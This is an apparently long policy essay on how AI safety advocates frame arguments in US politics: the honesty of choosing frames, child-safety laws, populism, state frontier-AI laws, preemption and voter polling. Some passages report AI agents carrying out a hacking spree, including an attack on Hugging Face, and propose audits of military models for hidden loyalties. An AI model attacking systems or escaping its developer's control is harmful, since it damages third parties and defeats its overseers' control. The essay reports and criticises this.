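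- **Independent audits.** Outside experts with clearance would examine military models for secret loyalties and hidden faults. They should answer to neither the developer nor the agency that uses the model.
- **Separate testers and users.** By mid-2026 the NSA was responsible for deciding which models were dangerous hackers, while reportedly using one itself. An agency in that position may be tempted to keep a useful flaw quiet.
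- **Shared access.** Courts, congressional staff and government inspectors would have AI as capable as the executive's, so that they could check its work. Several agencies and suppliers would share the most important systems. Every extra copy is also easier to steal, so this conflicts with the tight security that many advocates want.
- **Models that refuse illegal orders.** Developers would train military AI to obey the law even if a commander or president told it otherwise, which would restore some of the resistance that human soldiers provide.

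The last design could conflict with the appeals court's reasoning. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and upheld the decision to treat the model as a security risk. In one incident, the ordinary commercial version refused some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency on a solution. Refusing to help a public health agency is plainly different from refusing to fire on a crowd, but a commander can't know in advance which orders a model will reject. Under this ruling, the department could treat a supplier that built in such refusals as a risk to national security.

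## Is it honest to choose a frame for its effect?

An advocate can distrust the Pentagon and still tell it to deal with the threat from AI. Many advocates also talk to officials about China or terrorism, though they most fear losing control of AI. Whether that is dishonest depends on exactly what they do, because choosing a frame for its effect can mean at least four things.

### Four practices

The mildest way to choose a frame for its effect is to stress a true reason that the audience cares about. AE Studio did this when it talked to Republican lawmakers about Chinese theft. It believed what it told them and didn't hide its worry about losing control of AI. A doctor who talks to a smoker about his grandchildren instead of his arteries makes a similar choice.

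An advocate can also leave out their main reason for supporting a policy. Suppose a speaker most fears losing control of AI but mentions only competition with China when arguing to a committee for testing American models. Each sentence may be true, but the committee will misunderstand why the speaker came and what the speaker is likely to ask for next year.

Some advocates say different things to different audiences. Beall's "grand bargain" with China, for example, became a "narrow dialogue" when he spoke to a House committee. A narrow dialogue could be a step towards a grand bargain, so the two versions are compatible. They would conflict if he had told one audience that a deal with China was essential and the other that it was pointless.

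The worst practice is saying something you do not believe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Someone who shares their doubts but tells Congress that China is racing for it is lying. Outsiders can rarely prove this, because they would have to know what the speaker privately thinks. For example, *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (Alfour, 2026) criticised policy groups for avoiding the subject of extinction. A commenter replied that ControlAI, whose lobbying plan Alfour designed, had probably run an earlier campaign against deepfakes in bad faith, as a way to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, calls the campaign "a sincere effort" against a real problem and says that ControlAI has worked only on extinction risk since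 the end of 2024.

### True statements that mislead

Almost everybody condemns lying to Congress and accepts the use of a well-chosen example, but omissions are harder to judge. In an old story, men hunting the fourth-century bishop Athanasius met him on a river and, not recognising him, asked where Athanasius was. He answered that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on. Many people admire him for avoiding a lie. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading people is generally no better than lying to them, since the speaker wants them to form the same false belief. Athanasius had a good excuse for misleading his pursuers because they meant to harm him, but it would have excused a lie just as well. An advocate has no such excuse for lying to or misleading a committee member who wants to know what the advocate is worried about.

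However, silence misleads only when the listener assumes something false and the speaker lets it stand. Nobody expects a lobbyist to list every motive, and a listener who has made no assumption about the speaker's main worry hasn't been deceived about it. Miotti and colleagues give an example of misleading silence from the US Senate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a senator asked whether he had jobs in mind, Altman talked about jobs. Their account leaves out that he then gave a fuller answer, but only because another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, told the senators that he didn't think jobs were Altman's worst fear. Altman said that the industry could do significant harm to the world.

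Even stressing a true reason can be manipulative. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle describes manipulation as trying to push someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks they should be. On this account, an advocate who thinks lawmakers worry too little about Chinese theft can honestly try to alarm them. An advocate who thinks they already worry too much about China, but frightens them further to win support for model testing, is manipulating them even if every fact is correct.

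### The case for blunt speech

The harshest attack on tactical speech came from inside the AI safety community. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, report that many colleagues had argued that stopping AGI development would be best but is politically impossible, so advocates should push for something feasible and, to be taken seriously, keep quiet about stopping. Leahy and Alfour call this lying whenever it predictably leaves people with false beliefs, even if the speaker says nothing false.

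Leahy and Alfour's main example is the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. They say that many people in AI safety loudly endorsed these policies while privately believing that, in a saner world, all progress towards AGI would stop. Politicians and others then told Leahy and Alfour that they were in the minority, since most of the community evidently thought there was an acceptable way to continue. According to the essay, Dario Amodei used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

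This argument is stronger than the word "lying" suggests, because much of the harm falls on other advocates. Each advocate who holds back gains a little influence by looking reasonable and makes anyone who speaks openly look like a crank. If they all spoke at once, none of them would look odd. Leahy and Alfour imagine the leading safety organisations and donors jointly announcing that AGI progress should stop, and that there is more than a 10 percent chance that everybody dies if it doesn't.

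A commenter on the essay objected that most people don't call misleading silence a lie, and that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and is dishonest only if they pretend not to want $20. The commenter is right. Advocates can, for example, ask Congress for incident reports instead of a ban, as long as they don't suggest that incident reports would make them feel safe.

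*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that caution doesn't even work. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries about AI that improves itself and superintelligence that wipes out humanity, possibly starting within three years.

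Soares also reports that he and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is impressive for a book with such a title, though seven people is a tiny group. Members of Congress were more careful. Some praised the book in private, but none had agreed to endorse it publicly when he wrote.

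Soares and a friend disagree about what to learn from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares describes it as more or less a requirement that AI companies file annual safety reports, though it also required them to be able to shut their models down. He had urged its drafters to say plainly that AI could cause extinction. His friend, who helped write the bill, thought it failed because it was still slightly too controversial. Soares thinks the bill looked suspicious because it was so mild, since people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports. He quotes Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who described regulation as helping China or established companies, not as a response to an extinction threat.

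Soares admits that the evidence fits both views. A commenter pointed out that the companies and investors who lobbied against the bill would still have opposed a stronger one. Soares recalled telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation. An advocate who needs a vote this year could agree with everything he says about courage and still prefer the weaker bill.

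Soares's argument about credibility is harder to answer. An advocate who talks to a lawmaker only about biological weapons this year may have to return next year and explain that superintelligence could kill everyone. The lawmaker will reasonably wonder why nobody mentioned it before. Soares asks advocates to name the key issue plainly as they see it, not to be as frightening as possible. He thinks they can do so politely and then cooperate with a senator who disagrees.

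ControlAI requires its staff to be candid about extinction risk. It counts a lawmaker's public statement as a success only if the statement refers to extinction or to preventing superintelligence, and it treats staff time spent promoting concern about job loss or autonomous weapons as a failure. Miotti and colleagues say that politicians are unimpressed when an expert has signed one warning about extinction and then gone quiet, because people who feared for everyone's lives would keep talking about it. García Martínez similarly advises people who brief lawmakers that if they believe in the risk, concealing it helps nobody.

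ControlAI chooses its words for effect, but in its British campaign statement the warning about extinction comes before the sentence about security. A politician who signs because of security therefore knows what else ControlAI believes, so a group can make a security argument and still be candid.

Candid advocates would still not all sound alike. A commenter on Soares's essay explained that someone who puts the risk at around 25 percent can't honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because some ways of stopping it could make matters much worse. The joint announcement that Leahy and Alfour imagined would have required some people to overstate their confidence, which also misleads the public.

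### The case for adapting the message

Anyone who argues in public has to choose what to include. No briefing can cover everything an advocate believes about AI, and García Martínez chooses her examples as carefully as any lobbyist. This selection is a problem only when the speaker leaves out something that would change the listener's decision.

Allies don't need to share a motive. Hawks and safety advocates, for example, already support chip controls for different reasons. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "you don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." It adds that a parent, a farmer and a software developer respond to different harms, and that advocates should speak to each in terms they recognise.

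*tlevin's shortform* argues that AI safety advocates rely too much on the idea of the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice in politics without seeming extreme. Advocates hope that radical proposals will widen the window, but such proposals can also make them and their allies look unreasonable. A small reform is hard to reverse and makes the next one look more normal. This argument supports modest requests, but it gives no reason to hide larger hopes.

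Officials also have particular duties. The cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee is responsible for military networks, not for the future of humanity. Mitre gave the subcommittee's members a reason they had the authority to act on by talking about what AGI could do to those networks. A lawyer who thinks a law is cruel does much the same by showing a judge that it is unconstitutional.

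The political philosopher John Rawls gives a more general defence, arguing that when citizens decide basic political questions, they owe one another reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies could reasonably accept. Under this principle, an advocate who came to AI safety through a theory about the value of trillions of future lives may leave out the theory and talk about the safety of people now alive.

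Public reason, the idea that political arguments should rest on grounds that people with different philosophies can accept, doesn't justify leaving out loss of control. People object to dying whatever their philosophy, and a hawk who dismisses the danger usually disputes the facts. Public reason can therefore excuse an advocate for not explaining effective altruism to a senator, but not for hiding a belief that American companies might lose control of their AI and that it might kill people.

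In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls also discussed arguing from premises one doesn't share. He allowed it if the speaker is sincere and says openly that the premises are the listener's. An advocate who doesn't care which country leads in AI would be dishonest to pose as a hawk, but could honestly tell one, "You want America to stay ahead, and I think that goal gives you a reason to test these models."

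Adapting the message to the audience is hardest to defend when the stakes are highest. Suppose an advocate helps persuade a president to start a national superintelligence project by talking about China, but privately believes the project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. That belief is relevant whatever an official's duties are, and the president, who has a duty to protect the country, has reason to want to hear it.

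### What the attacks of 2026 show about trust

Advocates who were open about their views mostly did not have an easier time in 2026, which suggests that concealment is not the main reason advocates lose trust. The Pentagon campaign against effective altruism attacked a fear of extinction that the movement's members had expressed publicly for years, so more candour would have given critics more to quote. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics also used members' support for open borders against them. In a 2024 survey by the movement's forum, about 70 percent of members leaned left, which made them an easy target for Republicans.

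An October article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, shows this even more clearly. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) describes a premeditated effort to win public support for slowing AI down. One of the main pieces of evidence is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which about 1,300 employees of leading American laboratories asked for a slower pace. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Wang traced one of Guidelight's two leaders through a forum account opened in 2015 and a LinkedIn page, the other through campaign finance records, and Encode AI through the list of funders on its website.

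Nearly all of this was public because the people involved had disclosed it or the law required it. Disclosure didn't prevent this attack and made it much easier to write. The article shows that many of these people know one another and share donors, but not that any of them said something they didn't believe. A letter in which the signatories ask the government to slow down their own industry is hardly a disguised message.

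Openness would have helped more against the charge of hidden backing. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner in September, objected to groups that warn about AI with support from Anthropic's allies. The headline gets its force from the word "independent". A group that names its backers whenever it gives a warning leaves a reporter less to expose, although readers may still think the backers influence it.

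Jacob Coxon was open about the dangers of AI but was later accused of concealing help with his publicity. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Neither could be accused of using China to disguise his concerns. About two weeks later, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) alleged, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm representing prominent AI safety figures had booked his interviews, although he had said that he was not working with any third party. Anonymous sources are weak evidence, but if they were right, the damage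 came from Coxon's denial rather than his bluntness, and there would have been little to report if he had mentioned the firm.

Political spending on AI safety will probably lead to more such stories. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, described the spending before the midterm elections. Leicht, in *The flood*, warns that money which flows "too narrowly and visibly" raises suspicion and galvanises opponents. Publishing donors' names won't make a movement look broad if a handful of them pay for most of it. Leicht proposes funding a wider range of organisations.

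So openness would have prevented some of the 2026 attacks, mainly those about undisclosed help, but not the larger campaign. It helps more with people who haven't taken a side. A congressional aide who reads Wang's article may ask whether the advocate who visited last spring hid these connections. If the advocate mentioned them at the first meeting, the article won't surprise the aide. Nobody has measured how often this saves a relationship, and lawmakers who stop returning calls don't explain why. But concealment is unlikely to work for people who have written about superintelligence under their own names for ten years, since an aide can find their writing in a few minutes.

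### Two tests for a speaker

The first test is whether the speaker would be content for every audience to hear the talk. Advocates can still tailor talks to different audiences. AE Studio published an account of how it pitched Republicans, including the points that worked best, so Democrats and Chinese officials could read it too. An advocate fails the test if a talk works only when another audience doesn't hear it. For example, an advocate would fail by telling hawks that chip controls would keep America permanently ahead while telling Chinese scientists that the controls were a temporary step towards a treaty.

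A consistent liar could pass this test by telling everyone the same false story. The second test, which catches some of those cases, is whether the speaker would still want the policy if the stated reason vanished. If China gave up advanced AI, a hawk who wanted chip controls to hold China back would lose interest in them. An advocate who had told the committee that mandatory tests of American models would help beat China, but who still wanted the tests, would have another reason that the committee hadn't heard. This doesn't prove that the stated reason was false, since a policy can have two good reasons, but it shows the speaker what else to disclose.

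ControlAI does well on this test. It declines to support moratoriums on data centres because it says they don't deal with the extinction risk from superintelligence, even though they might slow AI down and have plenty of local supporters. If ControlAI only wanted to obstruct the industry, it would have joined those supporters.

An advocate who fails either test can often fix the problem by saying, "China is one reason to do this, but I'd want it anyway because I think we could lose control of these systems." Some hawks will lose interest when they hear that, but many of them would have withdrawn their support later, when the advocate asked for a rule that slowed down an American company.

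## Other frames: child safety, populism and consumer protection

Many people who want to restrain AI companies have no interest in China. Advocates can talk to parents about chatbots, to workers and churchgoers about the power of technology firms, and to state prosecutors about unsafe products. These appeals have helped put more binding rules on American AI developers than the security frame has, though few of the people who respond to them are thinking about extinction.

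### Child safety

Bereaved parents are the most effective messengers for child safety, because a senator will find it much harder to argue with them than to dispute a forecast about superintelligence. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son to suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Both families testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month.

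Officials of both parties responded quickly. In August 2025, 45 state and territorial attorneys general warned twelve AI companies about harm to children (Werner, 2025, *California AG to AI Industry*). In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited children's use of them (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

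In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept minors from using many companion chatbots.

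A company could comply fully with SB 243 and still train a model that helps terrorists make a virus. The lawsuits raise issues closer to catastrophic risk. In Garcia's case, a federal judge allowed claims that treated the chatbot app as a defective product to proceed. The parents suing OpenAI allege that it cut short its safety tests to release a model before Google's. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" while marketing ChatGPT to children.

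Rushed tests and ignored warnings could also lead a laboratory to lose control of a more capable model. If juries make these failures expensive, companies will have a reason to be more careful. But a company could instead build a separate chatbot for teenagers and change nothing else.

### Populism on the right and left

Populists describe AI as something a rich, unaccountable industry is doing to ordinary people. In September 2025, the psychology professor geoffreymiller made a version of this argument to a Washington audience that included Trump administration staff and clergy (*My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, 2025). He had found that talk of extinction left many people "weirdly unconcerned", so he spent most of his speech on what superintelligence would ruin even if everyone survived.

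He said that AI tutors would teach children the values of San Francisco, that husbands would lose their jobs and their role as breadwinners, and that artificial lovers would replace spouses. He called superintelligence a "false god" and compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate. He answered the China argument by saying that the two countries were "racing off a cliff" and could both simply stop. This reply fits the risk of losing control of AI better than most security arguments do, because the AI itself is the danger to both countries, but it works only if both governments believe that the danger is real.

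A commenter on the talk objected that the speaker had listed "rationalists", a community that includes many AI safety researchers, among the people who want to replace religion. The speaker answered that regulation and treaties were not enough and that moral stigma was the main social power available. Populists need villains, and they can easily cast safety researchers who live in the same city as AI developers, and sometimes work for them, in that role. The Pentagon's campaign against effective altruism a year later exploited a similar dislike.

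On the left, the main complaint is about money and jobs. Transformer reported that in June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take half the stock of major AI companies for a public wealth fund, and that Democrats in Congress proposed taxes on data centres or on AI use. These plans would share the profits of AI without making it safer. Public ownership of half of OpenAI might also make people keener for the company to grow.

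A commenter on *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* says a bill from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban building or upgrading any American data centre until Congress protects workers and sets up a pre-release review of AI models. The ban would slow frontier development more than anything the national security frame has produced. But the commenter also says Ocasio-Cortez calls AI a bubble, and someone who thinks AI is overrated may be satisfied with the worker protections and trade away the safety review.

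Data centres are the best local issue for populists. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill for a one-year data centre moratorium. But concern about jobs can also lead people to support data centres, since building one employs many workers. According to Transformer, unions helped defeat restrictions in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. A company can also move to a state that wants the construction work, and a ban on data centres doesn't require AI developers to test their models.

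### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

Child safety campaigners and populists won their biggest victory together. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules as Section 43201(c) of the Republicans' main tax and spending bill (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban so that states that regulated AI would lose access to some federal broadband money.

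Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so four of them would be enough to remove the ban if every Democrat opposed it. Josh Hawley of Missouri had already promised to try. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the pivotal senator. Her state had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she had worked for years on a federal bill about children's safety online.

On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses, provided that those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child safety groups thought this condition could make the exemption worthless. Allies of Steve Bannon attacked the deal as a gift to large technology companies. Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June, saying that the ban could let those companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives".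 Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Cruz in the majority.

State officials had helped make opposition respectable for Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the ban, largely in defence of states' rights. Attorneys general of both parties also wrote to Congress. The California Attorney General's Office says Rob Bonta sent several letters arguing that states could respond more flexibly to a fast-changing technology.

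Supporters of the ban, who lost, made most of the security arguments, using them as reasons to override the states. Some opponents mentioned catastrophic risk. Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year ban, but nothing suggests that this decided Blackburn's vote. The ban had passed the House because of the China argument, but that argument was not enough once a few Republicans had to choose between technology companies and parents.

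The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the ban's supporters were probably going to lose anyway and had no reason to go on record against child safety laws. By November House leaders were considering another attempt to pass the ban, through the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*).

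### Consumer protection and public safety

Less than three months after the vote, Newsom signed SB 53, the first of three state laws that apply directly to frontier developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The law also protects whistleblowers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control.

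Two other states have gone further on particular points. From January 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so one with a weak framework could pass.

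None of the three laws requires a company to get state approval before releasing a model. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Still, the laws impose legal duties that cover loss of control.

Regulators can also apply older laws to AI. The FTC acts against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which include misleading customers about how safe a product is. If a company advertises careful testing and then lets its models escape, the FTC may have a case without a new AI law. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency made these demands of OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also asked for marketing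 material.

This approach has two weaknesses. A company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception, so enforcement may lead companies to promise less. The FTC is also open to political pressure. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demand came on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. This doesn't prove retaliation, and OpenAI also received a demand for documents, but a president could misuse consumer protection much as he could misuse security powers.

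In November, California turned to another old law, public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with a right that everybody shares, such as safe roads or clean water. Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over the attacks its AI agents had carried out that summer, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

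California's complaint against OpenAI, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, dismisses "science fiction fantasies of ‘rogue’ AI systems" but also warns of "a future loss-of-control event". It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Bonta can thus make loss of control a legal issue without asking a judge to believe that AI wants anything. His negligence argument only requires that the company was careless, whereas the security frame works best when there is an enemy.

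If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models before and after release. Such an order would intervene more in an AI lab's operations than any federal measure now in force. But the allegations are still unproven, and the case could take a very long time. Local governments in California sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019.

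Republican officials have made a similar case against OpenAI. Forkast reports that in August 2026 Iowa's attorney general led 15 other states in demanding that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack. All 16 states voted for Trump in 2024. The Iowa Attorney General's Office said that OpenAI's failure to ensure its products were safe threatened the states with "imminent risk of substantial harm". Alabama followed with a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026). Three weeks later Trump called fears of AI a hoax. Many Republicans who wouldn't join an AI safety campaign evidently still think the state should punish companies for dangerous products.

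### Preemption through 2026

The defence bill passed without preemption, so Trump acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

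An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make state legislators more cautious. Virginia legislators held back on AI bills that session, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), even though the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for naming the state laws it considered onerous. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems with a weaker law based on notices. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had challenged the 2024 law in court, but no judge had yet ruled. Nationwide, though, the number of state AI bills kept rising.

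Even Blackburn now supported a form of preemption. Her January 2026 bill, described in National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), would override some state laws but replace them with broad federal rules. This was consistent with her objection in 2025 to removing state protections before Congress had passed its own. The White House's March framework would give states much less in return. It would shield developers from lawsuits and create no new regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

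In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted some state laws for three years in exchange for federally licensed audits of frontier developers. Security concerns helped persuade Trahan to accept that exchange. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, she wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had moved her to support the bill.

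Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and that his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. It was unclear how much state law the draft would override. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the state frontier laws would survive, but the law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought the draft could preempt all three.

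In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state frontier laws. It would not override state protections for minors.

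That month the FTC also proposed a policy statement saying that federal consumer law could override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's old one. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission had no such power. In Congress, eleven AI bills had passed committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

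On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws stricter than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers in January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Their control of Congress makes a federal law on the industry's terms less likely, but Trump can veto a bill that follows Trahan's approach.

### What voters care about

AI was not among voters' main concerns in 2026. Gallup found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran mattered most to them (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The economy also came first in a Pew Research Center survey (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

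People say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask about it directly. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, respondents were more concerned than excited by about three to one and preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by about ten to one, with little difference between the parties. But in September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and only 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks very serious. The two polls asked different questions, and a Republican can support safety standards without feeling strongly about them. YouGov also began its poll four days after Trump called the danger a hoax, which may have widened the gap.

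*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans had only a small edge on whom voters trusted with AI. Advocates may therefore do better by linking AI to an issue voters already rank highly, such as the cost of living. In September, the House passed a bill meant to make data centres pay for the new power they need, while the safety bills were still pending.

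### Comparing the frames

| Frame | Reach by party | Binding force won | Fit with loss of control | Effect on racing | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Hawks in both parties, mainly Republicans | Chip export controls; no lasting safety duties on developers | Poor for accidents at American companies | Can speed up a race with China | High: the same words justify building faster |
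| Child safety | Very broad in both parties | State chatbot laws and lawsuits | Poor, except where lawsuits expose rushed testing | Little | Medium: companies can accept rules for minors to protect the rest of their business |
| Populism | Both wings, but few party leaders | Helped to stop the 2025 ban on state rules; some local limits on data centres | Mixed: it can include extinction among many grievances | Slows building at home, which hawks will call a gift to China | High: politicians can redirect the anger at safety researchers |
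| Consumer protection and public safety | Broad, especially among state attorneys general | State frontier laws and subpoenas | Good, because it treats accidents as negligence | Slight so far, since the duties cost little | Medium: a president can influence the FTC, but not 50 states |

The ratings in the table are judgements, and the categories overlap. SB 53, for example, deals with biological weapons as well as accidents, so its supporters could use security arguments too. The table covers the United States, where states can pass their own laws, while advocates in a more centralised country such as Britain have no equivalent of California's attorney general.

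An advocate worried about extinction might object that the popular frames produce rules about chatbots and leave frontier development alone. Legislators have limited time, and after passing a law on companion chatbots they can tell voters that they have dealt with AI, even though the law doesn't affect a laboratory training a dangerous model.

Defenders of the popular frames reply that these frames build enforcement powers and coalitions that advocates can use later. Some evidence supports this. In September 2025 Bonta was talking to Sam Altman about children's use of ChatGPT, and fourteen months later he sued OpenAI over its agents. Florida sued over harm to children in June 2026 and joined the states' demand about Hugging Face in August. But California and Florida had their legal powers long before chatbots existed, and might have acted on the attack without the earlier work on child safety.

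The Senate's 99 to 1 vote is better evidence. Senators who wanted to protect children and musicians kept the states free to regulate AI, and California then passed a law on catastrophic risk. Supporters of preemption seem to have learned from this. The FRONTIER Act leaves protections for minors in place, so child safety groups have much less reason to oppose it, and AI safety advocates might have to defend the state frontier laws without those groups' help.
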